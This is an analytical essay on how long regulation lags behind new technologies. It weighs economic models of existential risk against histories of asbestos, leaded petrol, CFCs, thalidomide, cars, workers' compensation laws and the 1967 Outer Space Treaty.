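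That is too optimistic for most technologies, because a mature technology usually has more users and greater capabilities than a new one and can do more damage. If the yearly risk rises steadily from zero to its full level as the technology matures, the exposure before the speed-up equals 6.4 years at full risk. After the speed-up, it is 14 years with a fixed lag, 6.0 in the mixed case and 1.3 with a proportional lag. In the mixed case, the danger from each technology hardly changes even though the technical gap grows 2.5-fold, because the lag is shorter but half of it now falls after the technology has matured.

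For step risks, it matters most whether the gap is above or below 1. If a technology matures in ten equally risky steps, eight happen without a rule before the speed-up, and all ten do afterwards in both the fixed and the mixed case. Once the rule comes after the last step, further delay adds no step risk from that technology. In the mixed example, the rule comes after the last step with any speed-up greater than about 1.7.

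Gan's model has no such delay, since the regulator commits to a rule for the whole period of rapid development. In its main scenario, which uses figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that period lasts 18 months at full speed. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rule that took six years from the start of that period would arrive four and a half years after it ended.

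### Safety spending that rises with wealth

Some economists argue that faster technological progress makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the most detailed case in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

The simplest model has no policy, and the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each level of risk. If total risk over all future years is finite, acceleration lowers it. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Stopping progress altogether eventually leads to catastrophe in this model, because even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if it lasts long enough. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the risk for a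 while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more. At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later the planner spends more and more, and the risk falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as an economy grows. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that, in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, faster growth raises the yearly risk but reduces the number of risky years.

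They illustrate this with a simulation in which technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the current risk is 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the risk begins to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, which the authors think the evidence supports.

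The planner in this model responds instantly. Safety spending begins when technology reaches a certain level, and faster growth brings that level sooner, so F is zero. The model therefore assumes the technical-pace hypothesis and can't be evidence for it. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, made a related objection to the earlier version, in a comment quoted on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that it treats policy as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also includes the caveat that poor coordination could prevent the safety spending.

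Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy, and they give an example in which the result fails. In the example, policy improves with time, however fast technology advances, and reduces the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. Technology raises the risk in proportion to a power of (1 + t). If that power is 0.5, total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If faster technological progress raises the power to 1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

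Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risks, which they call transition risks. Without any policy response, acceleration doesn't change total risk if each experiment is equally risky regardless of how many others are under way. It raises total risk if simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence. Policy can change this where one safety measure covers many experiments, as when wastewater monitoring detects an outbreak from any laboratory, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself. In the abstract of a revised version from December 2025, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate can still be finite if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage of that version quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential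 Risk and Growth”* (2026).

A policy that follows technology with a fixed lag falls between one that responds instantly and one that ignores technology. The 2024 paper doesn't model this case, but its formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose officials always choose the level of safety that would have been best for the technology of L years ago. Under the simulation's parameters, the lag multiplies the yearly risk by e^(1.2gL) once safety spending is well under way, where g is the growth rate of technology. The last column below gives the total risk over a given amount of technological progress, where 1 is the risk at 2 per cent growth with no lag.

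| | Growth | Lag | Yearly risk multiplied by | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 2% | 16 years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fivefold, fixed lag | 10% | 16 years | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Fivefold, mixed lag | 10% | 8 years | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Fivefold, proportional lag | 10% | 3.2 years | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Tenfold, fixed lag | 20% | 16 years | 47 | 4.7 |
| Tenfold, mixed lag | 20% | 7 years | 5.4 | 0.5 |

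If the lag is entirely fixed, a fivefold speed-up leaves total risk about the same, because the yearly risk is much higher but the dangerous period is much shorter. A tenfold speed-up roughly triples total risk. Time at each level of technology falls in proportion to the speed-up, while the yearly risk from outdated policy grows exponentially, so if any part of the lag is fixed, the added risk eventually outweighs the benefit of a shorter dangerous period. In the mixed case, this happens only with a speed-up of more than twentyfold.

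These thresholds are sensitive to the parameters, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to make the illustration clear. In an appendix, they use other researchers' estimates to derive a much stronger effect of safety spending on risk. With that figure, the 1.2 in the exponent becomes about 1.5, and a fivefold speed-up with a fixed lag raises total risk by about a third.

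## Case comparisons: does regulation follow invention, commercial spread or visible harm?

Finding out how much of a governance lag is fixed requires dating real cases by the same kinds of events, because the measured lag depends heavily on which events are chosen.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the editors of its studies of past hazards asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, and what regulators then did about it and when. The comparison below asks the same two questions about each case and adds two earlier dates.

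### Seven cases dated by one procedure

The cases are asbestos, cars, leaded petrol, CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), thalidomide (a sedative that caused severe birth defects), lasers designed to blind soldiers, and human cloning.

In the table, demonstration is the year somebody first made the substance or device and showed that it worked, and commercial spread is the year regular sales began. Visible harm is the year harm was first seen, even if nobody acted on it. The rule is the first binding limit on the hazard that covered a whole country or, where no country could control the hazard alone, many countries. Statutes and regulations are dated to the year the government passed or issued them, and treaties to the year they were ready for states to join. The figures in brackets are the number of years from each event to the rule.

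| Case | Demonstration | First regular sale | Visible harm | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Ancient | 1879 (52) | 1898 (33) | 1931, British factory regulations |
| Cars | 1886 (80) | 1896 (70) | 1899 (67) | 1966, US vehicle safety act |
| Leaded petrol | 1921 (52) | 1923 (50) | 1924 (49) | 1973, US limits on lead |
| CFCs | 1928 (59) | 1931 (56) | 1974 (13) | 1987, Montreal Protocol |
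| Thalidomide | 1954 (8) | 1957 (5) | 1961 (1) | 1962, US drug amendments |
| Blinding lasers | 1960 (35) | None | None | 1995, protocol to a weapons treaty |
| Human cloning | 1997 (1) | None | None | 1998, Council of Europe protocol |

Each choice of rule is debatable. Britain's 1931 regulations made asbestos factories control their dust but did not protect people who worked with asbestos elsewhere. The American act of 1966 was the first to give a national government general power to set safety standards for new cars. The Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate lead in petrol, but the table uses the American rule because leaded petrol was invented in the United States and its history there is much better documented.

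For CFCs, blinding lasers and cloning, the rules in the table are treaties. CFCs do the same damage whichever country releases them. An army is unlikely to give up a weapon that its enemies keep, and a clinic banned in one country can move to another.

Some of the start dates are also uncertain. Serious Science's *Biosphere — Climate Interactions* dates the invention of CFCs to 1928, while Jacobsen, in *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, dates it to the 1930s. Asbestos has no demonstration date because people have used it since antiquity, so its count starts with industrial mining in Quebec. Nobody has publicly proved that a person can be cloned, so the count for cloning starts with the nearest equivalent, the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997.

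### Which start date gives the steadiest lag

None of the three starting points predicts well when regulation will come. The lags run from 1 to 80 years after demonstration, from 5 to 70 after first sale, and from 1 to 67 after visible harm. The range for visible harm would be much narrower than the other two if harm were what prompted lawmakers to act. Relative to their average, the lags from harm vary slightly more than those from demonstration and clearly more than those from first sale.

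Four of the five lags from first sale fall between 50 and 70 years, but this may reflect political timing rather than support the fixed-time hypothesis. Three of those four rules date from between 1966 and 1987, when the United States was passing many consumer and environmental laws. The products they regulate (cars, leaded petrol and CFCs) had all gone on sale between 1896 and 1931. A change in politics in the 1960s would have produced lags of about half a century for all three, even if no step in the lawmaking took nearly that long.

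### CFCs and the choice of rule

The measured delay in regulating CFCs depends heavily on which event and which rule are chosen. Thomas Midgley's team at Frigidaire, then part of General Motors, developed CFCs to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. According to Jacobsen's account, world production had reached nearly a million tons a year by the early 1970s.

In 1972 the chemist Sherwood Rowland heard at a conference that almost all of the world's production of one CFC was still in the air. In 1974 he and Mario Molina published a paper explaining that the molecules would drift up into the stratosphere over decades, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine, and each chlorine atom would destroy thousands of ozone molecules in a chain reaction. In 1985 British scientists in Antarctica reported that end-of-winter ozone levels above them had fallen by 40 per cent.

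The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. That was 59 years after the first synthesis, 13 years after the Rowland and Molina paper and two years after the report of the ozone hole. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), which adds fifteen months to each figure.

The United States regulated sooner. The US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger in September 1976, and the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a phase-out of CFCs in spray cans the following spring (CPSC 1977). In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered the ban. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency, lists the stages: manufacturers had to stop making the gases for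 most sprays in October 1978, stop filling cans with them in December and stop shipping the cans between states the following April. The ban came 50 years after CFCs were first synthesized, four years after the 1974 paper and seven years before the ozone hole, when nobody had yet observed the damage.

CFCs in spray cans were easy to regulate. Industry had already cut its use of them there from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, since other propellants and mechanical pumps worked nearly as well. CPSC reported an estimate that the ban would cost the aerosol industry up to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save up to $240 million a year because the alternatives were cheaper.

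Refrigerators and air conditioners had no obvious alternative to CFCs. In 1978 EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in cooling equipment, but it did not issue general limits on production until August 1988, according to its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The same country, with the same evidence about the same chemicals, took four years to regulate one use and fourteen to regulate the rest. The availability of substitutes explains that difference better than the pace of the institutions or the spread of the technology.

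Governments revised the Montreal Protocol quickly. The 1987 text required CFC production to be halved by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Revising rules therefore doesn't always take longer than writing the first ones, although by then the damage was measurable and substitutes were being developed.

### Which harm counts

Thalidomide is the best example of regulation following visible harm. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957. In November 1961 doctors linked it to babies with missing or shortened limbs. Eleven months later the US Congress passed amendments that required drug makers to prove their products worked and gave regulators more power over testing.

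Even this case is less tidy than the table suggests. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before Congress, so the disaster revived an existing proposal. Thalidomide had never gone on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it under a 1938 law that itself followed a mass poisoning by a liquid medicine in 1937. Britain and West Germany, where thalidomide had been on sale, acted later. Britain passed its Medicines Act in 1968, and West Germany passed a comprehensive law on drug approval in 1976. The lag after the same disaster was therefore one year in the United States, seven in Britain and fifteen in West Germany.

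Cars count against visible harm as the starting point for regulation. A driver killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899, and road deaths rose over the next 67 years before the federal government took general control of car safety standards. The harm was obvious and immediate, but Americans mostly blamed drivers and made rules for them early, such as Connecticut's 1901 speed limit. In November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the design of the cars, and the federal safety act followed ten months later. If "visible harm" means harm that people attribute to the part of the technology the rule governs, the lag for cars is about one year instead of 67.

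The history of leaded petrol, told in Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, has the same ambiguity. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the surgeon general asked the industry about this, Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, replied that it had given the question serious thought but had no experimental data. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, some after violent hallucinations, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites.

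New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the surgeon general called a conference, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public noticed. A scientific committee then spent seven months studying 252 men who worked with petrol or vehicles. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might show otherwise. It recommended regulations and further research.

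In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit on the additive, the manufacturer agreed to it, and the pressure for binding rules disappeared. The voluntary limit came two years after the deaths, and the binding limit came 49 years after them. The quick voluntary response probably delayed the binding limit, which is a reason not to treat it as a step towards binding regulation.

For about forty years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive and in Mexican farmers, and he concluded that such levels were natural and therefore safe. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that they weren't natural. By carefully keeping modern lead out of his samples, he found that industrial activity had raised the amount in human bodies to about 600 times its earlier level. The Senate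 held hearings in 1966, and EPA issued its final rule on 6 December 1973. Herbert Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence appeared in 1979.

Regulation of leaded petrol came 51 years after the first warning, 49 after the workers' deaths, eight after Patterson's paper and six before Needleman's study. Perhaps none of these events was decisive. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016) explains that the Clean Air Act Congress passed in 1970 set emission standards that no existing technology could meet. General Motors chose catalytic converters to meet them, and lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effect on children. EPA's medical officers still pressed for a separate health rule because they feared that lead would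 come back if somebody invented a converter without platinum.

In 1898, British factory inspectors described the harm asbestos did to workers. Britain introduced regulations in 1931, a year after a government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. It didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999, so the lag from the inspectors' report is 33 years if measured to the regulations and 101 if measured to the ban.

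Counting the lag from the last alarm before the rule makes harm look like an excellent predictor, but the method is circular. Historians remember those alarms because a rule followed them, and the method ignores every alarm that came to nothing, such as the deaths of 1924. Counted this way, the lag is one year for asbestos (from the 1930 study), one for cars (from Nader's book), one for thalidomide and two for the Montreal Protocol (from the ozone hole). For leaded petrol it is eight years from Patterson's paper, or three from General Motors' announcement in 1970. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* found many cases in which regulators ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. An alarm seems to lead to a rule within a year or two when the politics, the evidence and the substitutes are already in place. The short lags therefore describe the end of the process and are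 little help in estimating how long the whole process takes.

### Harm that takes years to appear

Neither hypothesis explains all of the delay in these cases. Asbestos fibres typically take between 20 and 50 years to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. CFCs take decades to reach the part of the atmosphere where they do their damage. These periods are part of F, the fixed years, because they don't shorten when a technology spreads faster, but institutional reform wouldn't shorten them either.

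The seven cases differ greatly in how quickly the harm became visible. A car crash injures people at once. Thalidomide damaged a fetus in early pregnancy, so the result was visible within about eight months. Lead builds up in the body over years. At the 1925 conference, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisoning. The lack of visible poisoning after 27 months showed almost nothing about the safety of lead, though it would have been a fair test of a drug like thalidomide.

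Natural latency matters a lot for asbestos and CFCs, but it can't be the main reason for long lags in general, because cars have the longest lag in the table and no latency. For asbestos and CFCs, latency also means that harm continues after regulation. *The Precautionary Principle*, a page by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, puts asbestos deaths in six West European countries at 500,000 by 2029, many of them from exposure decades earlier. Rowland and Molina estimated that ozone loss would go on for years even if governments banned CFCs immediately.

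Suppose a material causes a disease 30 years after exposure, and a million people will eventually work with it. If they start at a steady rate over 60 years, half a million have been exposed when the first cases appear. If they all start within 12 years, the whole million have been exposed by then, the last of them 18 years earlier. Regulation may take no more years to arrive in the second case, but it comes too late to prevent anyone's first exposure.

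Latency is less rigid than this for two reasons. The first is that doctors need enough cases to notice a pattern. If a substance harms one user in ten thousand, they will not see a pattern among the first thousand users. Faster spread produces enough cases sooner, which shortens this part of the delay, though never below the time the harm takes to develop.

Researchers can sometimes identify a danger before its damage is observed. Rowland and Molina predicted ozone loss by calculation eleven years before the Antarctic measurements were published. The British team's records also held evidence for years before anyone recognised it. When somebody studied them in 1984, they showed that ozone had been falling since the 1960s. With lead, the wait was long mainly because nobody independent was looking. Patterson used Greenland ice and old skeletal remains, and a similarly patient scientist might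 have found much the same thing earlier. Faster research, whether or not AI does it, could therefore shorten the search for evidence considerably. It could not shorten the time a tumour takes to develop, although it might find an earlier sign of one.

### Rules made before harm

Governments restricted blinding lasers and human cloning before either came into use, so there is no date of spread or harm from which to measure a lag. Nobody can estimate a negative lag either, because the harm may never come.

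Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, and in October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The 35-year gap is misleading, since for most of that time armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser to foreign buyers. The protocol came less than a year after that offer, although Sweden and the Red Cross had been arguing for a ban since the 1980s.

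The Council of Europe opened its protocol on human cloning for signature in January 1998, eleven months after Dolly the sheep was announced, and the protocol entered into force in 2001. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 had already made it a crime to clone a human embryo. If national laws count, the lag is minus seven years.

Several things made these rules quick, and few of them carry over to other hazards. No industry depended on either technology, and hardly anybody lost money from a ban. Both bans could be attached to an existing agreement: the laser protocol to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons whose members were already due to meet, and the cloning protocol to a convention on biomedicine that had opened for signature in April 1997. The objection in each case was also moral and easy to state, so nobody had to wait for statistics. (The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is another rule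 that came before the harm, and gene editing is a harder case than cloning because doctors want it for treatment.)

A law can also come early because the industry wants it. Parinandi (2023) recounts in *What Happens When the States Regulate First* that Samuel Morse demonstrated the telegraph in 1844 and New Jersey passed the first state law on it in 1845. State legislatures had almost no staff then, so a lack of resources can't have been much of an obstacle to early regulation. New Jersey's law concerned where companies could put up their lines. Companies couldn't build without permission to cross land, so the question arose from the start. Fewer states adopted laws that placed duties on the companies, such as keeping messages private or accepting every customer's messages.

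These cases show that counting from harm makes governments look slower than they are. When a rule prevents the harm altogether, there is no date to count from, so the comparison includes only failures and late successes. The American ban on CFC sprays would probably have dropped out too if every country had copied it in 1978 and extended it to refrigerators, because there might then have been no ozone hole to report.

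### Faster and slower spread

Comparing technologies that spread at different speeds is the sharpest test of the two hypotheses, and three of the seven cases allow a rough comparison. CFCs took about 44 years to go from synthesis to production of nearly a million tons a year. Leaded petrol spread much faster. By 1937, sixteen years after Midgley's discovery, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive. Thalidomide took about seven years from synthesis to its peak, when it was on sale in dozens of countries.

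| | Maturation time | Lag from demonstration | Technical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 44 years | 59 years | 1.3 |
| Leaded petrol | 16 years | 52 years | 3.3 |
| Thalidomide | 7 years | 8 years | 1.1 |

CFCs and leaded petrol fit the fixed-time hypothesis well, with a lag elasticity of about 0.1. Leaded petrol spread nearly three times as fast as CFCs but was regulated hardly any sooner. If the lag had scaled with maturation time, the United States would have limited lead in petrol around 1942. But CFCs and thalidomide fit the technical-pace hypothesis just as well, with an elasticity of about 1.1.

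Three cases, each with a different measure of maturity, can't settle the question, but they suggest that the timing of regulation depends more on the type of harm than on how fast the technology spreads. Thalidomide caused unmistakable injuries in newborns, and doctors could trace each case to the drug. Lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points, and none of them could prove it. If thalidomide had instead lowered intelligence slightly, it might have stayed on sale for decades, however fast it had spread.

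This also complicates forecasts about faster technologies. The technical-pace hypothesis is plausible if new hazards resemble thalidomide, but not if they resemble lead.

### One reform in 48 state legislatures

Another approach is to hold the technology constant and compare many lawmakers. American workmen's compensation laws, Ogburn's main example of cultural lag, suit this approach well because every state faced the same kinds of machines and could adopt the same remedy, but the states acted at very different times.

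Pavalko (1989), in *State Timing of Policy Adoption*, used event-history analysis to study how fast the states legislated between 1909 and 1929. The method suits definite, fairly abrupt changes, as *Using event history analysis in historical research* explains, and the passage of a statute is such a change. For each year, the researcher takes the states that could still pass the law and estimates how a state's characteristics affect its chance of doing so that year. A state leaves the group once it has legislated. A state that never legislates stays in the group to the end, so its inaction also counts as evidence. Parinandi used the same method for telegraph right-of-way laws. Delaware still had no such law in 1860, so it counted in every year from 1845.

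Pavalko found that states acted sooner where work accidents led to more litigation, where productivity was higher and where non-agricultural workers outnumbered agricultural ones. The presence and interests of business and labour groups did not affect how soon states acted.

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, later ran a similar analysis and reached the same conclusion about litigation. Excluding train accidents, state supreme courts decided 154 workplace accident cases in 1900 and 490 in 1911. In Washington state, which passed its compensation law in 1911, the number rose from six in 1904 to 53 in 1910, and the cost of insuring an employer against claims more than tripled. Across the country, a law that weakened employers' defences in court raised a state's chance of adopting workers' compensation in a given year by 7.9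 percentage points.

The accidents themselves had little effect. States whose manufacturing was concentrated in more dangerous industries did not legislate sooner, and on average the late adopters had a more dangerous mix of industries. This evidence suggests that legislators acted because the harm had become expensive and unpredictable for employers, who then joined the unions and insurers in asking for a new system. Fishback and Kantor found that unions had a strong effect, which contradicts Pavalko, but they measured union strength indirectly, from the mix of industries in each state. The finding about litigation is more reliable because both studies reached it.

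This helps explain why leaded petrol took so long to regulate. Unlike a worker who lost an arm and could sue their employer, a child with lead in its blood had nobody in particular to sue, and the manufacturers had no reason to want a new law. The difference also gives some support to the argument that rules need disputes in order to develop.

That support has limits. Much of the rise in litigation came from changes in the law. As legislatures and judges cut back employers' defences, the outcome of a case became harder to predict, and more people went to court. So the disputes depended partly on how fast institutions changed, not only on the spread of machines. Both studies also begin around 1909, after most of Ogburn's half-century had passed, and they explain which states acted first better than why none had acted earlier.

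The individual histories contain some plainly fixed delays. New York passed a compulsory workers' compensation law in 1910, a court struck it down in 1911, and the state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another in 1913. Missouri's legislature passed a law in 1919, but voters rejected it and its successors until 1926. Mississippi, the last state to act, did so in 1948, 38 years after New York's first attempt. That gap between states adopting the same reform is longer than the entire lag from harm to regulation for asbestos, CFCs or thalidomide.

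### Cases missing from the table

The seven cases leave out states that had not yet legislated. Each technology is in the table because somebody eventually governed it. The lag for a hazard that still has no rule is unknown but longer than the time that has passed so far, so leaving such hazards out makes the typical lag look too short. The European Environment Agency's studies have a similar problem, since their *Introduction* (2013) describes the first volume as a history of a selection of hazards. People choose cases like these because the harm became famous, which also leaves out technologies that worried people and turned out to be safe.

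Leaving out technologies that have no rule yet can make governments appear to be getting faster. In the table, the lag from demonstration is 80 years for cars, 52 for leaded petrol, 59 for CFCs and one for cloning. In 2026, a technology first demonstrated in 1997 can't appear with a lag of more than 29 years. If half the technologies of the 1990s were going to wait 60 years for a rule, none of those would be in the table yet, and the lag would appear to have fallen sharply.

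## Case history: spaceflight from Sputnik to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. Spaceflight is a useful case because its milestones have exact dates and one United Nations committee has dealt with it since the 1950s. Since then, the technology has gone through a decade of very fast change, about 45 years of steady use and a second surge.

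### Proposals before the first satellite

Lawyers were writing about space law long before anyone could reach space. *The Province of All Mankind*, Buono's history of American space diplomacy, traces the idea to a Belgian lawyer writing in 1910 and the first book about it to 1932.

Governments also proposed controls before Sputnik. *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Galloway, 1997) reports that on 12 January 1957 the United States sent the UN a memorandum asking for arms control to cover the new rockets. That August the Western powers proposed an inspection system for outer space as part of a disarmament plan. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration*, the Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile, did not accept.

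The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a week the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, urged the UN to bring missiles in outer space under control. The Harvard Crimson's *Russian UN Delegation Declines US Proposals* (1957) reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spoke after Lodge and did not mention the idea.

Lawmakers therefore had plenty of warning, but they disagreed about whether it was too soon to act. Seven months before Sputnik, the US Navy's chief lawyer, Chester Ward, compared writing space law to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. Others wanted to act early because governments had failed to put the atomic bomb under international control in the 1940s. President Eisenhower told the General Assembly in September 1960 that barriers to agreement were "lower than they will ever be again".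 Ward's and Eisenhower's arguments are the two halves of the dilemma that Collingridge described twenty years later.

### Ten years of launches and resolutions

| Date | Years after Sputnik | Spaceflight | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | 0 | Sputnik | |
| 13 December 1958 | 1.2 | | Temporary UN space committee |
| 12 December 1959 | 2.2 | | Permanent UN space committee |
| 12 April 1961 | 3.5 | Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | |
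| 20 December 1961 | 4.2 | | General Assembly resolution 1721 |
| 5 August 1963 | 5.8 | | Partial nuclear test ban signed |
| 17 October 1963 | 6.0 | | Resolution against weapons of mass destruction in orbit |
| 13 December 1963 | 6.2 | | Declaration of Legal Principles |
| 18 March 1965 | 7.5 | Alexei Leonov makes the first spacewalk | |
| 3 February 1966 | 8.3 | Luna 9 makes the first soft landing on the Moon | |
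| 16 June 1966 | 8.7 | | American and Soviet draft treaties |
| 27 January 1967 | 9.3 | | Outer Space Treaty opens for signature |
| 10 October 1967 | 10.0 | | Outer Space Treaty enters into force |
| 20 July 1969 | 11.8 | Apollo 11 lands two people on the Moon | |

The early delays were political. The Soviet Union wanted a committee with equal numbers from East and West. The General Assembly instead gave the Soviet bloc three of the eighteen seats on the temporary committee, and those three members stayed away, according to *Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*. The permanent committee, known as COPUOS, resolved the dispute by agreeing to decide everything by consensus. Its legal subcommittee first met in 1962, according to *COPUOS History*, a page from the UN's space office, UNOOSA.

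In Resolution 1721, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), the UN General Assembly commended to states the principles that international law applies in space, and that all are free to explore space and celestial bodies but no nation may appropriate them. The resolution also asked states to report their launches for a public registry.

Weapons in space were harder to regulate. Between 1960 and 1962 the Soviet Union refused to limit space to peaceful uses unless the United States gave up its foreign short- and medium-range missile bases. It dropped that condition after the test ban. On 19 September 1963 Gromyko announced that the Soviet government wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and four weeks later the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to refrain from putting them there. The Declaration of Legal Principles followed in December.

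The United States pressed for a treaty in 1965 and 1966 to keep up the momentum of arms control, according to the U.S. Department of State. In December 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told the General Assembly that a treaty covering the Moon would be needed within a few years. The Soviet probe Luna 9 landed on the Moon within six weeks. Buono writes that officials in the State Department and the legal subcommittee worried that astronauts might get there before any agreement banned territorial claims.

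President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts on 16 June, and talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80 per cent of the text. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States soon accepted the Soviet preference for covering all of space.

Two disputes took longer to settle. The Americans wanted access to foreign bases on the Moon at all times, while the Soviets wanted visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviets also wanted any country that hosted a satellite-tracking station for one state to offer the same to every other state. The Americans gave way on access and the Soviets on tracking stations, and the General Assembly approved the text on 19 December.

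### What the treaty required and what it left open

States that join the treaty promise not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. They may not claim territory in space. They may use the Moon only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres there. Each state is responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise the companies' activities. A state that launches an object is liable for damage the object causes to other states.

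The drafters left a great deal out of the treaty. Conventional weapons in orbit remained legal, which India's delegation called "disastrous". Spy satellites and anti-satellite weapons also remained legal. The treaty has no procedure for inspecting a satellite in orbit, so each side had to rely on its own tracking. It does not define peaceful use or settle whether a company may keep what it mines on the Moon. Any state may leave on a year's notice.

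Much of this vagueness was deliberate. Dembling, a member of the American delegation, recalls in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997) that the subcommittee wanted "maximum results in a minimum time" and therefore chose general principles over detailed rules. The subcommittee had already spent several sessions on separate agreements about rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. It put a short article on each into the treaty and left the details for later.

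Two days before the treaty was signed, the Soviet military successfully tested a missile that entered a partial orbit so that it could approach the United States from the south, where American radar was weakest. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, disclosed the weapon in November 1967, he argued that it did not break the treaty because it never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed.

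### Why it took about ten years

The lag from Sputnik to the date the treaty opened for signature is 9.3 years, using the same kind of end date as for the treaties in the earlier comparison. Counting from June 1944, when a German V-2 rocket first reached space, makes it 22.6 years. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* dates the start of serious negotiation to 1962 and counts about five years from then.

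On one reading, rules for space came quickly because the technology advanced quickly. The best evidence is the change in how officials treated the Moon. In 1959 the temporary committee gave celestial bodies no priority because it thought early exploration unlikely, but by July 1966 the delegates in Geneva wanted rules in place before anyone landed. The Institute of International Law (1963), a body of jurists, had also cited the "rapidity of scientific and technical progress" as a reason for urgent regulation. If the Moon race had gone at half the speed, the delegates would have had little reason to hurry in 1966.

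But the pace of the technology does not explain why the Soviet Union refused limits in 1957 and accepted them in 1963. Another possible explanation is that two governments controlled the technology and came to want the same limits. A National Reconnaissance Office paper shows that the United States had already decided against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The US deputy defense secretary had said that an American programme would only provoke a Soviet one. Missiles on land and in submarines were also cheaper and more accurate than weapons in orbit.

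Critics at the time complained that the treaty banned only what neither side wanted to do. The Soviet missile test supports their complaint, since the treaty did not ban the one orbital weapon that a superpower did want. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study based on 21 interviews and ten arms control treaties, describes a similar pattern, in which diplomats often prepare a text for years or decades and then wait for a political opening. It also lists weapons of declining military value among the areas where arms control has succeeded.

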